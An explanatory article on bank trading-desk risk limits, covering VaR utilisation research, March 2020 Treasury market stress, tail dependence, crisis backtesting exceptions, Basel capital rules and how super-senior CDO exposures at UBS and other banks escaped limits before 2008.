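When a limit changes, the reason often lies with the bank rather than the market. Bräuning and colleagues found that the combination of bank and month explained about 35% of the variation in limit changes, while the combination of asset class and month, plus each bank's average, explained only 5%. Changes to a corporate bond desk's limit therefore have more in common with changes at the same bank's currency desk than with changes at other banks' corporate bond desks.

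Adding the asset class to the bank and month raised the explained share by another 10 percentage points, which the economists attribute to each bank's own decisions about asset classes. This increase deserves less weight because sorting the roughly 39,000 desk-months into some 6,000 small groups at random would have added about 8 points. The currency study has a similar problem. Factors common to a bank on a given day explained 13% of limit changes, but with only about five currency desks per bank, a share of that size could arise even if every limit changed independently.

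Bank capital is probably one of the common factors. Bräuning and colleagues estimate that when a bank's Tier 1 ratio (its core capital relative to its risk-weighted assets) was one percentage point higher, the sum of its desk limits was about 20% higher. This would follow if banks pass capital down a hierarchy, but a bank might also raise both its capital ratio and its limits because it expects a good year.

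Banks also tend to raise limits for desks that use more of them. Barbiero and colleagues found that high utilisation at currency desks over the previous 20 trading days tended to precede an increase in the limit. Bräuning and colleagues found that after a rise in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to move, desks traded more, took more VaR and earned more per dollar of VaR. Their limits rose some weeks later. The economists call this "winner-picking", meaning that banks move limits towards desks with profitable client business. But managers may have been giving way to desks whose VaR had risen with the market. The two explanations are hard to separate because volatility increases both profit and VaR.

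### When a rival closes a desk

Banks may give profitable desks higher limits, but a higher limit also lets a desk earn more, so the effect of profit on limits is hard to isolate. Bräuning and colleagues therefore studied closures of competing desks, which can make a desk more profitable for reasons outside its own bank. Suppose bank A stops dealing in municipal bonds as part of a change in strategy. Bank B's municipal bond desk now has less competition and can earn more per dollar of VaR. If B raises that desk's limit and the bank's total limit is roughly fixed, it has to cut limits elsewhere, perhaps on corporate bonds.

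For each bank, asset class and period, the economists calculated the limits of desks that other banks had closed as a share of all limits in that class. The table shows their estimates of what followed a one-standard-deviation increase in this share. The figures for limits, and all those in the right-hand column, are for the next period.

| Measure | Same asset class | Other asset classes |
|---|---|---|
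| Turnover | +5%, not statistically significant | −13% |
| Positions | +15% | −10% |
| VaR used | +2%, not statistically significant | −13% |
| VaR limit | +15% | −14% |
| Utilisation | No clear change | No clear change |

The two limit figures are percentages of different amounts, so they are not evidence that banks transfer limits dollar for dollar. If bank B had limits of $20 million on municipal bonds and $100 million on everything else, the figures would mean a $3 million increase in the municipal bond limit and a $14 million cut in the rest. The 14% comes from an estimate that controls for everything else happening at the same bank in the same period. Without that control, the fall in other asset classes is 8%.

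A larger problem is that the regressions compare banks within the same asset class and period. These banks all face the same closures, except that each bank's figure omits its own, so the comparison is between banks that closed a desk and banks that did not. Some of the 15% may therefore be a fall in the closing bank's limits instead of a rise in its rivals'. The closing bank may also have raised limits in its other asset classes because it had spare VaR to allocate. That would still be reallocation, but the bank chose to close its own desk, so the closure is not an outside event. The direction of the result is plausible and fits the large share of limit changes shared by desks at the same bank, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

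### What desks do as they approach a limit

Li and colleagues compared each Treasury desk's utilisation with the change in its positions over the following days. When utilisation doubled, say from 30% to 60%, the desk's net position was about 4% smaller a week later than it would otherwise have been. (The paper gives 5.8%, but it treats a doubling as a change of 1 in the logarithm, when the actual change is 0.69.) Gross positions fell by only about 1.4%, which makes sense because offsetting positions add little to VaR. Desks adjusted their newer holdings first, by selling bonds bought within the past 30 days or by buying fewer from clients.

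A desk that has just bought a large block of bonds from a client will have high utilisation and would probably sell the bonds soon even without a limit. To deal with this, the economists used changes in limits at the same bank's other desks. These changes reflect the whole bank's willingness to take risk, which also affects a Treasury desk's utilisation, but they have little to do with what that desk recently bought. Estimated this way, the weekly effect was about four times as large. This is better evidence that limits cause desks to sell, but it isn't conclusive, because a bank that cuts limits everywhere may also tell its Treasury traders directly to be careful.

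The type of limit mattered too. Eleven of the 18 desks had a DV01 limit as well as a VaR limit. When the economists included both, VaR utilisation affected net positions about five times as strongly as DV01 utilisation for securities alone, and about twice as strongly with derivatives included.

Desks also earned more per unit of risk as they approached their limits. After a desk's utilisation doubled, its average daily profit on new trades over the next week rose by about 6% of VaR, or roughly $270,000 for a desk with a VaR of $4.2 million. Desks may have charged clients more or turned down less profitable trades. Some of the increase could be arithmetic, though. If a desk's VaR is unusually high today and returns to normal next week, profit divided by VaR will rise even if profit stays the same.

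Two studies from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston examine what happens when desk limits change. Bräuning and Stein (2024), in *The Effect of Primary Dealer Constraints on Intermediation in the Treasury Market*, studied 14 banks with primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with the Federal Reserve and bid at government debt auctions. They defined a surprise as the part of a limit change that they could not predict from market-wide movements and the desk's own record. A typical surprise tightening, equal to about 0.5% of limits, reduced dealers' net Treasury positions by 2.1% and turnover by 1.7%. It also widened the gap between buying and selling prices by 2.4%.

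It would be odd for a 0.5% cut in limits to have such an effect on desks that use less than half of them. The explanation may be that many of the largest surprises were public holidays abroad, when a bank's foreign desk closed and its limit temporarily disappeared. The desk's traders were also off work, so the market lost their trading as well as the limit. Bräuning and Stein got similar results when they excluded holidays, but the effects came mainly from the years before 2020. They found no effect on Treasury bills, which add little to VaR because their prices barely move. This suggests that VaR limits had some influence of their own.

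Barbiero and colleagues used a similar method for currencies. A typical surprise tightening of limits widened the gap between buying and selling prices by about 6%. If investors were also moving out of a currency, it fell about a third more than it otherwise would have. The effect on exchange rates disappeared after about three months, perhaps because other dealers stepped in.

### March 2020

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, investment funds and foreign central banks rushed to sell US Treasury securities for cash. Prices became much more volatile, which raised VaR even for desks that had not traded. According to Li and colleagues, average utilisation at Treasury desks approached 100%, more than three times its usual level. On Friday 13 March, utilisation at individual desks ranged from 15% to 108%, but a bank could not use another bank's spare limit.

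Banks raised limits, but late and by too little to offset the increase in VaR. On any given day that month, a desk had a 3% chance of having its limit raised, which amounts to about eight increases over the month across the dozen or so desks then in the sample. No bank cut a limit. Utilisation fell in early April but stayed high until June.

The Federal Reserve began emergency purchases of Treasury securities on 16 March. Desks with above-median utilisation on the 13th then reduced their net positions by more than other desks did. Doubling a dealer's utilisation made it about 12 percentage points more likely to sell to the Federal Reserve the next day and reduced its purchases from clients by about 10%. Dealers close to their limits also accepted lower prices, but only by around half a cent per $100 of bonds. When a dealer sold more to the Federal Reserve, it bought more from clients, including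 bonds that the Federal Reserve was not buying that day. This is consistent with the sales freeing part of a limit that covered all of the dealer's bonds.

Anderson, McArthur and Wang (2022), in *Internal Risk Limits of Dealers and Corporate Bond Market Making*, found that corporate bond desks' limits came closer to binding in March 2020 and that dealers relaxed them by less than their risk had risen. Desks with tighter limits later added less to their inventories, especially during the crisis.

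Besides desk limits, the leverage ratio, a capital requirement based on size rather than risk, may also have led dealers to hold back. Li and colleagues found no clear relation between a bank's distance from its minimum leverage ratio and its Treasury positions. Bräuning and Stein found that after regulators decided on 1 April 2020 to exempt Treasury securities from the ratio temporarily, dealers at banks with a ratio one percentage point lower increased their gross positions by about 9% more than others. The two results are compatible. The leverage ratio counts gross positions and averages them over a quarter, so it can affect how large a dealer's holdings become over several weeks. VaR depends on net positions and responds to volatility within days, so it better explains what dealers did in mid-March.

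### Why desks leave so much unused

One explanation for low utilisation is precaution. A desk that normally uses 25% of its limit can absorb a fourfold increase in VaR before it breaches. In March 2020, VaR at the average Treasury desk more than tripled, so a limit of four times normal use is not especially generous in a crisis of that size. Traders also have a personal reason to avoid breaches. Li and colleagues heard from compliance staff, in what the paper describes as casual conversations, that large banks impose substantial fines for them.

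Desks appear to start cutting risk well before they reach 100% of their limits, as they should if they keep a buffer deliberately. When a Treasury desk's utilisation was in the top quarter of its own range for the past year, its net position grew by about 3% less the next day than when utilisation was in the bottom quarter. For a typical desk, the top quarter starts at roughly 40%. The closures at rival banks provide similar evidence, since limits in other asset classes fell by 14% and the VaR used there fell by 13%. Desks with three-quarters of their limits unused would have had no need to react if only the ceiling mattered. However, a bank that moved business from corporate to municipal bonds would reduce both the limit and the VaR of its corporate bond desks, even if the lower limit did not cause the lower VaR. Bräuning and Stein warn that utilisation does not necessarily indicate how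 constrained a bank is, because its preferred level of risk may be well below the limit.

The alternative is that many limits are loose. An American bank has to follow its escalation procedures after a breach and justify any limit increase with written analysis, so it has a reason to set a limit high from the start and leave it there. Precaution cannot plausibly explain the tenth of desks that use less than 2.3% of their limit, because their VaR could rise more than fortyfold before reaching it. Some of these desks may be winding down, may trade mostly during the day, or may have a tighter limit on something else, such as position size, but the VaR limit does not constrain the others.

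Each explanation is probably right for some desks. To find out which one applies to a desk, a supervisor could ask how much of its VaR limit the desk's present positions would have used in March 2020. If a desk that now uses 25% of its limit would have reached 90%, the limit includes a sensible buffer. But if usage would have risen only from 2% to 8%, the bank could cut the limit by three-quarters without affecting the desk's business.

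### Did the limits prevent losses?

None of these studies can answer this question. All market-making desks that report to regulators must have a limit of some kind, so there is no group without limits to compare them with. Comparing desks with tight and loose limits would not solve the problem, because a bank is likely to give tighter limits to the desks it worries about.

In March 2020, limits may even have cost banks money. Treasury prices recovered once the Federal Reserve was buying on a large scale, so a desk that sold mid-month to stay within its limit probably sold near the low point. But the bank could not have known that the Federal Reserve would buy so much, and if prices had kept falling, the same sale would have saved money. One crisis is not enough to judge whether the limits were worth having, and eight years of data on Treasury desks contain little else as severe.

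The data also leave out much of what a risk manager would want to know. They show that a utilisation of 108% is a breach, but not whether it was approved, which would be in the bank's own records. Bräuning and colleagues' sample covers only market-making desks. Banks take market risk elsewhere too, so their public disclosures show higher VaR. Most importantly, utilisation is calculated from VaR, which can miss rare losses entirely.

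## What happens to diversified limits in a crisis?

VaR limits of $60 million for desk A and $80 million for desk B fit within a bank limit of $100 million only if the desks' results are uncorrelated. In a crisis, investors who need cash sell whatever they can find a buyer for, so markets that are usually unrelated can fall on the same days. The table shows the effect on the bank if both desks had been using their full limits and keep the same positions.

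| Market conditions | Desk A's VaR | Desk B's VaR | Bank's VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlation 0 | $60m | $80m | $100m |
| Correlation 0.5 | $60m | $80m | $122m |
| Correlation 1 | $60m | $80m | $140m |
| Volatility doubles, correlation 0 | $120m | $160m | $200m |
| Volatility doubles, correlation 0.5 | $120m | $160m | $243m |

If only the correlation rises, neither desk breaches its limit, so neither desk head has a reason to act. A doubling of volatility increases the bank's risk more, but it is easy to notice because each desk's utilisation jumps to 200%. If both desks then sell half their positions, they are back within their limits, but at a correlation of 0.5 the bank's VaR is still $122 million. To bring it down to $100 million, the desks would have to cut their positions to about 41% of the original size. Their own limits require a cut only to 50%, so someone at the centre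 has to order the rest.

If both desks used only a quarter of their limits, as the median desk does, the bank's VaR in the last row would be $61 million. At a correlation of 0.5, volatility would then have to rise to about 3.3 times its normal level before the bank exceeded its limit. Treasury desks' VaR rose roughly that much in March 2020.

### Tail dependence

A correlation summarises how two desks' results move together over all days, most of which are uneventful. Limits exist mainly for the bad days, so a risk manager also needs to know how likely desk B is to have an extreme loss when desk A has one. Rank each desk's daily loss against its own record, so that a rank of 0.99 means a loss worse than on 99% of days. If *U* is A's rank and *V* is B's, the coefficient of tail dependence is

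*λ* = lim P(*V* > *u* | *U* > *u*) as *u* → 1

The joint distribution of *U* and *V* is called a copula. It describes how the desks' bad days coincide, separately from how much each desk loses on them. The table compares two copulas with the same correlation parameter, 0.5. For each level of rarity, it shows the chance that B has a loss that rare if A does.

| Rarity of the loss | Normal copula | t copula, four degrees of freedom |
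|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100 | 13% | 29% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 5% | 26% |
| In the limit (*λ*) | 0% | 25% |

Under the normal copula, the worse A's loss is, the less likely B is to have an equally rare one. The chance vanishes in the limit for any correlation below 1. Under the t copula it levels off at about a quarter. The formula, which *Behaviour of multivariate tail dependence coefficients* takes from Demarta and McNeil, in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, is

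*λ* = 2*T*(−√((*ν* + 1)(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)))

where *r* is the correlation, *ν* the number of degrees of freedom and *T* the cumulative distribution function of a t distribution with *ν* + 1 degrees of freedom.

One way to produce a t copula is to draw two correlated normal results and multiply both by the same random number, which represents how turbulent the day is. On a very turbulent day, both results are likely to be large, whatever the correlation between them. The multiplier varies more with fewer degrees of freedom. With four degrees of freedom, *λ* is about 8% even at a correlation of zero, so two uncorrelated desks can have their worst days together.

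A bank can estimate a correlation correctly and still be unprepared for a disaster. If the results of desks A and B jointly follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and zero correlation, standalone 99% VaRs of $60 million and $80 million combine to $100 million, as they would for uncorrelated normal results. But the bank's loss on the worst day in 1,000 is about $191 million, compared with $133 million for normal results. The loss is larger partly because each desk has larger extreme losses and partly because the desks are more likely to have them on the same day.

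### What calm periods hide

A bank that estimated only the correlation would get 0.5 for both copulas in the table. To tell them apart, it would have to count the days on which both desks lost more than their 99% VaR. In four years of trading, or about 1,000 days, the normal copula implies 1.3 such days on average and the t copula 2.9. A bank that observed two could not tell which copula was right. If those four years were calm, the shared multiplier may never have been large, and the data would show almost nothing about what happens when it is. Frahm et al. (2005), in *Estimating the tail dependence coefficient*, caution that ordinary correlation is not always suitable for measuring dependence between financial markets, particularly in extreme events.

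Higher volatility can raise a measured correlation on its own, which is a reasonable objection to the idea that correlations rise in a crisis. Suppose each desk's result is the sum of a market-wide part with a variance of 1 and an independent part with a variance of 9. The correlation between the desks is 1/10, or 0.1. If the volatility of the market-wide part triples, its variance becomes 9 and the correlation becomes 9/18, or 0.5, although each desk is as sensitive to the market as before. Studying only volatile days has a similar effect. If the results of desks A and B are normally distributed with a true correlation of 0.3, a sample of days on which A's results have four times their usual variance will show a correlation of about 0.53.

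It is true that a higher measured correlation does not prove that the links between markets have changed. But the desks lose money together either way, and a limit based on a correlation of 0.1 is too generous when the correlation is 0.5. The remedy depends on why the correlation rose. If market-wide volatility explains the rise, a model that tracks this volatility can anticipate much of it, but if the links themselves have changed, the bank needs scenarios that its recent data do not contain.

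### Evidence from 1998

In January 1999 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC 1999) drew lessons from the turmoil that began in Asia in 1997 and spread to Russia and Latin America. Firm-wide VaR had worked quite well at several institutions, but once losses occurred, their managers and directors found they could tolerate smaller losses than their approved VaR limits implied. The losses generally had little effect on the worst-hit banks' reported capital, but those banks' share prices fell disproportionately, and some outsiders took even losses within the accepted range as evidence of poor risk management.

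The two or three days a year when losses exceed a fully used VaR limit can come close together in a crisis, though a board may expect them to be spread out. Losses above VaR clustered in this way at six large American banks after Russia defaulted in August 1998, according to a study by Berkowitz and O'Brien that O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) summarise in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*. Over 1998 to 2000 as a whole, however, those banks' VaRs were too high.

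The OCC also described hedges that failed because of the event they were meant to cover. Before the Russian crisis, some banks had signed rouble forward contracts with Russian banks. When the rouble fell, some of the Russian banks defaulted, leaving their counterparties with exposures they thought they had hedged. A correlation estimated from past exchange rates would not have included this risk, because the hedge depended on the Russian bank being able to pay.

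### Backtesting exceptions, 2007 to 2009

The next crisis began in the third quarter of 2007. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007) gives the number of exceptions at five banks that quarter. The last column shows how many exceptions a correct model would produce on average in 63 trading days.

| Bank | VaR probability | Exceptions | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
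| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | 3.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | 3.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3.2 |

UBS had not reported an exception since 1998, and 16 in one quarter is far more than bad luck would explain. Goldman Sachs's five are much less unusual, because a correct model would produce at least that many in about one of every five quarters. Lehman Brothers had almost exactly the expected number and failed a year later. *Exceptions to the rule* concludes that exceptions did not predict which banks would get into trouble.

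Credit Suisse responded by announcing that it would assume higher correlations between assets in its models. Exceptions continued, and Campbell's *The risk of value-at-risk* reports that they rose sharply across the world's leading banks in 2008. According to Credit Suisse's *Form 6-K* (2009), the Swiss regulator FINMA added CHF 18.0 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets because the bank had more than ten exceptions. At the 8% requirement then in force, this increase required about CHF 1.4 billion of additional capital.

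Credit Suisse also reported significant losses from hedges in December 2008. The indices it had used as hedges rallied while the markets for the underlying assets fell, so standard hedges stopped working. Suppose a bank owns $1 billion of corporate bonds and has bought protection on an index of similar companies. If the bonds fall by 3%, the protection would normally offset perhaps $25 million of the $30 million loss. If investors instead become less worried about the companies in the index while the bonds keep falling, the bank loses money on both the bonds and the protection.

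O'Brien and Szerszen used confidential daily data from five large American banks, which makes their study more informative than counts for a single quarter. Before June 2007, the banks' 99% VaRs were roughly twice as high as their results justified, and exceptions were close to zero. During the crisis, three banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. A 10% rate means 25 exceptions in a 250-day year. These figures probably understate the problem, because the daily results included fees and interest, which VaR leaves out.

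The banks' VaRs adjusted over months, although volatility had changed within weeks. Three of the five used historical simulation, which applies the market moves of past days to the bank's current positions and ranks the resulting losses. With three years of data, or 750 trading days, the 99% VaR is about the eighth-largest loss. A new crisis therefore has to produce about eight large losses before crisis days alone determine the figure. Banks also added new market data with an average delay of about a month.

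A bank-wide VaR can be too low because each desk's VaR is too low, because the desks offset each other less than expected, or both. The five banks' data do not show how much of the error came from volatility and how much from correlation, but the slow adjustment suggests that underestimated volatility was a large part of the problem. O'Brien and Szerszen also tested a GARCH model, which updates its volatility forecast after each day's result. During the crisis, it had fewer exceptions than the banks' own VaRs and the exceptions did not cluster, though it overreacted to large single-day losses. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated the model from each bank's total profit and loss, so it cannot show how much risk comes from each desk, which a limit hierarchy requires.

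### When many banks sell at once

A VaR model that reacts faster to volatility can also force banks to sell at the same time. Suppose ten banks hold the same kind of bond, each at its VaR limit, and volatility rises by 10%. To stay within their limits, all ten must cut their positions by about 9%. One bank selling alone would hardly move the price, but when all ten sell, prices fall further and become more volatile, which raises every bank's VaR again. If each 1% cut in their combined holdings raises volatility by 0.5%, each round of sales is smaller than the last, and the banks end up cutting about 17% in total. If it raises volatility by 1% or more, selling can't bring VaR back within the limits, and the sales stop only when other investors buy or the banks relax their limits.

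O'Brien and Szerszen cite work by Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand from 2004 and 2009 for the argument that VaR constraints can worsen market instability in this way. VaR treats market prices as independent of the bank's own trades, which is a fair approximation for one small bank but a poor one for ten large banks with similar limits. The same process can also raise correlations. A bank that is over its limit because of corporate bonds it can't sell may sell shares instead, which spreads the fall to a market that had no problems of its own.

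Conversely, if volatility halves, a desk can double its position without using more of its limit, so banks can build up their largest holdings in calm markets. Adrian and Shin (2014), also cited by O'Brien and Szerszen, found that the VaRs of large financial institutions followed market volatility strongly but with a delay. They argued that this makes banks take more risk in good times and less in bad ones.

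O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that the feedback was strong in 2007 and 2008. The five banks' VaRs rose together, but over months, and a limit cannot force a sudden sale if measured risk barely moves. The slow models that caused so many exceptions may have prevented some selling. Banks also had other reasons to sell, such as losses and difficulty borrowing. The evidence from Treasury desks in March 2020 fits the theory better, since VaR rose within days and desks closer to their limits cut their positions by more. The theory seems right that this feedback can happen, but how much it matters in a particular crisis depends on how close desks are to their limits and how quickly VaR responds.

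### Stressed VaR

A bank calculates stressed VaR by applying market data from a past crisis to its current positions. If volatility in that crisis was double the present level and the correlation was 0.5, desks A and B have a combined stressed VaR of $243 million when they use their full limits. The board could restrict stressed VaR to $100 million, but then the desks could use only about $25 million and $33 million of ordinary VaR. If profits are proportional to positions, this would cost the bank almost 60% of its trading profit. The board could instead approve $243 million and make sure the bank has the capital for it. That leaves the positions unchanged but gives the directors a better idea of what they have agreed to.

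The crisis data stay fixed for months at a time, so a rise in current volatility does not push a desk over a stressed limit, and a calm market does not let the desk build a larger position. Stressed limits should therefore cause less selling in a crisis than ordinary VaR limits.

The current capital standard, set out in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, applies the same idea to expected shortfall at 97.5%. The bank searches a history reaching back to at least 2007 for the 12 months that would have been worst for its present portfolio. Some of today's risk factors lack data that old, so it uses a reduced set and scales up the result:

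ES = ES(reduced, stressed) × max(ES(full, current) / ES(reduced, current), 1)

If these three figures are $180 million, $100 million and $90 million, the requirement is based on $200 million. The standard also assumes that some positions take longer to sell. It sets a horizon of 60 days instead of 10 for the credit spreads of risky companies. This makes the expected shortfall of a portfolio exposed only to those spreads about 2.4 times as large.

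The worst year for the whole portfolio may not be bad for every desk. Government bonds gained in 2008 as shares fell, so a bank that uses 2008 as its stress year counts desk A's bonds as a hedge for desk B's shares, even though both fell in 2022. Crisis data also help only with risks that the model includes, so they won't show the danger in a position that the bank records as nearly riskless.

### Limits on stress losses

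In 1999 the OCC advised banks to consider setting hard limits, or triggers for management action, on the losses they would tolerate in stress tests. Such limits are easy to divide among desks because losses in a single scenario add up. If yields rise by one percentage point and shares fall by 20%, desk A might lose $70 million and desk B $130 million, a total of $200 million. The bank can divide a $200 million limit between them without estimating correlations, because the scenario already specifies which markets fall together.

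Choosing the scenarios is difficult. The OCC noted that banks may be unwilling to spend money on measuring events that managers believe will never happen. It wanted traders involved because they know best where their portfolios are vulnerable, and risk staff because they are independent. A trader who knows the scenarios can still build a position that does well in all of them and badly in one that is missing. A longer list of scenarios reduces this danger but adds limits to monitor.

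Managers may also learn to ignore the large losses that severe scenarios project, so the OCC wanted senior managers to review and approve any decision not to reduce a material exposure. A regulator can instead base a capital charge on stress tests. In 2008 FINMA introduced one for hedge fund positions and added it in full to the VaR-based charge. For Credit Suisse this came to CHF 9.8 billion of risk-weighted assets. Adding the charges is safer than assuming that one offsets the other, but it partly counts the same positions twice.

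### Basel's cap on diversification credit

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also limits how much a bank's capital requirement can benefit from diversification. The bank calculates the expected shortfall of its whole portfolio, using its own estimates of correlation. It then calculates a separate figure for each of five risk classes (interest rates, credit spreads, shares, currencies and commodities) and adds them up as if all five had their worst losses together. The requirement for risks that the bank can model is the average:

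capital = 0.5 × ES(whole portfolio) + 0.5 × Σ ES(each class)

Suppose desk A has only interest rate risk, desk B has only share price risk, and their stressed expected shortfalls are $60 million and $80 million. At zero correlation, the two parts of the formula are $100 million and $140 million, which average $120 million, so the bank keeps half of its $40 million diversification credit. This is equivalent to assuming a correlation of about 0.46, so the formula covers a moderate rise in correlation but not a crisis in which the two desks' losses become perfectly correlated.

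The formula raises measured risk most for a bank whose desks hedge each other. At a correlation of −0.6, the whole portfolio's expected shortfall is $65 million, but the formula gives about $103 million, or 58% more. This gives the bank less reason to hold bonds that gain when shares fall. Whether that is a mistake depends on how reliable the hedge is, but the formula gives reliable and doubtful hedges the same weight.

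The cap doesn't limit diversification credit within a risk class. If A and B both traded government bonds, one in dollars and one in euros, the interest rate class would be the whole portfolio, so both halves of the formula would give $100 million. The bank would keep the full diversification credit based on its own correlation estimate. Desks that trade similar instruments are the most likely to lose money together in a crisis, so a bank that relies on the capital formula for its desk limits has no protection where it may need it most. The bank could apply the same average to desks instead of risk classes, which at zero correlation would reduce the two limits to $50 million and about $67 million. If the correlation then rose to 1, the bank would exceed its $100 million limit by 17% instead of 40%.

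## Which exposures did limits miss before 2008?

Better correlation estimates help only with positions whose risk the model captures. Before 2008, several banks owned tens of billions of dollars of mortgage securities that used almost none of the banks' VaR limits, because their models treated the securities as nearly riskless. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), by bank supervisors from five countries, compares 11 large banks and securities firms. It identifies the main source of their 2007 losses as concentrated holdings of securities linked to subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit records).

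### Super-senior tranches

Banks pooled thousands of these mortgages and sold bonds that ranked in order of priority. The lowest-ranking bonds took the first losses on the pool, and the highest-ranking ones lost money only after the rest had lost everything. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeated the process by buying bonds, often low-ranking ones, from many pools and dividing the combined payments into layers, or tranches. The top layer, called the super-senior tranche, ranked above even the other tranches rated AAA, the highest credit rating.

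Suppose a CDO owns BBB-rated bonds from 100 mortgage pools. Each bond loses nothing until its pool has lost 10%, and is worthless once the pool has lost 13%. The CDO's lower tranches absorb the first losses, up to 40% of its assets, and the super-senior tranche absorbs losses on the other 60%. The table assumes every pool loses the same share.

| Loss on each mortgage pool | Loss on the BBB bonds | Loss on the super-senior tranche |
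|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.2% | 40% | 0% |
| 12.1% | 70% | 50% |
| 13% | 100% | 100% |

The tranche goes from untouched to worthless as mortgage losses rise by less than two percentage points. It is very safe if a few pools do badly and the rest do well, but not if house prices fall nationwide. An AAA corporate bond depends much more on how one company does. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the regulator's report on UBS, adds that the rating agencies had not allowed for how suddenly the lower tranches could disappear.

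### How $10 billion becomes zero

A VaR model needs a history of prices, and super-senior tranches were too new and too rarely traded to have a useful one. The Senior Supervisors Group found that some banks therefore used the price history of AAA corporate bonds as a proxy. Those prices had barely moved during several calm years.

Suppose a desk buys $10 billion of super-senior tranches, and its model uses a corporate credit spread whose daily changes have a standard deviation of 1 basis point. If the position loses $4 million for each basis point the spread widens, its one-day 99% VaR is 2.33 × $4 million, or about $9.3 million. That would fit within even the average Treasury desk's VaR limit of $12.2 million.

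The desk then buys a hedge that pays for the first 2% of losses, up to $200 million. According to the proxy history, this is enough. The annual change in the spread has a standard deviation of 15.8 basis points, so the spread should widen by more than about 49 basis points, a loss of $196 million, in only one year in a thousand. Risk staff conclude that the desk has hedged the position completely and record a net exposure of zero.

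| Fall in value | Loss on the position | Hedge pays | Loss to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100m | $100m | $0 |
| 2% | $200m | $200m | $0 |
| 5% | $500m | $200m | $300m |
| 20% | $2,000m | $200m | $1,800m |

If the tranches fall by 20%, the bank loses $1.8 billion on a position missing from its reports. The VaR limit doesn't restrict the size of the position either. The desk could buy another $10 billion with the same kind of hedge and still use none of the limit.

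A stress test would catch the problem only if it used different data. Several firms that lost money had based their VaR and their stress tests on the same price history, so the tests gave them no new information. In the example, a 100-basis-point rise in spreads, about twice the rise in the worst year in a thousand, would appear to cost the bank only $200 million after the hedge.

### UBS

UBS owned about $50 billion of super-senior tranches when the crisis began. Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* quotes parts of the April 2008 report in which UBS explained its losses to shareholders. UBS had bought $20.8 billion of the tranches from other firms. The rest came from CDOs its own CDO desk had put together.

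The costliest positions, which UBS called Amplified Mortgage Portfolio (AMPS) trades, resembled the invented example. Relying on a statistical analysis of past price movements, the desk generally bought protection on 2% to 4% of a position's face value and "considered the position as fully hedged." These trades produced about 63% of UBS's super-senior losses in 2007, which made up half of the bank's total losses. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* puts the total at $18.7 billion, which implies AMPS losses of nearly $6 billion.

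UBS bought protection on other tranches from monoline insurers, which specialised in guaranteeing bonds. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS had overlooked the link between the insurers and the CDOs. If the CDOs lost value, the insurers would owe money to many banks at once and might be unable to pay. The desk had not yet bought any direct hedge for a third group of tranches.

UBS treated the super-senior tranches as having no effect on VaR, so they did not appear in important internal risk reports. Senior managers saw the bank's mortgage positions only net of hedges, in reports that deducted the whole position even if the hedge covered only the first 2%. By August 2007, UBS had CHF 173.8 billion of positions that would lose money if the US mortgage market fell and CHF 66.1 billion that would gain.

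Other controls might have limited the size of these positions, but UBS either lacked them or used them too late. Most business lines had no ceiling on the face value of their holdings. Senior managers had discussed limits on balance sheet growth since 2005, but a risk committee rejected hard limits in March 2007, and the bank introduced them only in the middle of that year. UBS also approved AMPS trades one by one, when the desk already owned the tranches. The Commission thought a review of AMPS as a new line of business might have led to a ceiling.

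UBS's measures also made growth look prudent. While the desk was collecting mortgage bonds for a new CDO, it left them unhedged. After completing the CDO, it kept the super-senior tranche and bought a hedge, so managers believed that completing each deal reduced the bank's risk. In the second quarter of 2007, managers added more tranches and considered asking for higher limits.

The same faith in AAA ratings caused losses in the separate unit that managed UBS's spare cash. The unit held about $30 billion in highly rated asset-backed securities, which it thought it could sell within a month. It couldn't, and UBS wrote them down by almost $2 billion.

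Internal auditors had told a risk committee that a CDO's lower tranches could erode quickly. The committee ordered a study of whether the investment bank had similar positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. By mid-2008, UBS had written down its super-senior investments by about $21.7 billion, or 43% of the original $50 billion, more than twice the 20% fall in the example.

### Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley

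Citigroup had a large exposure to tranches it did not own. Some of the CDOs it arranged financed their super-senior tranches with commercial paper, short-term debt that the CDO had to replace every few weeks or months. To attract buyers, Citigroup issued liquidity puts, which were promises to buy the paper if other investors stopped buying it. The puts covered about $25 billion of paper. When investors stopped buying in 2007, Citigroup had to buy assets that were losing value. Until then, a VaR model had no position to measure. A limit on holdings would also have missed the puts unless it counted the full amount that Citigroup might have to buy.

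Limits that count only contractual obligations also miss some exposures. According to the Senior Supervisors Group, some firms rescued investment vehicles that they had no legal obligation to support, because they feared for their reputations. To limit this exposure, a bank would have to guess in advance which vehicles it would feel bound to rescue.

Merrill Lynch's exposure grew as it kept the CDO tranches it could not sell. The insurer AIG had once taken much of the risk on super-senior tranches, but the business kept growing without AIG, according to the FCIC, the commission that the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis. If the super-senior tranche is 60% of a CDO and goes unsold, the arranging bank keeps $600 million from each $1 billion deal, or $30 billion after 50 deals. The bank collects fees on each deal immediately, while the unsold tranches accumulate. In July 2008 Merrill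 sold CDOs with a face value of $30.6 billion for $6.7 billion, and lent the buyer three-quarters of the price.

A group of traders at Morgan Stanley correctly expected subprime mortgages to fail and bought protection on roughly $2 billion of lower-rated CDO tranches. They covered the annual cost by selling protection on a much larger amount of super-senior tranches. Morgan Stanley lost about $9 billion on the trade in 2007.

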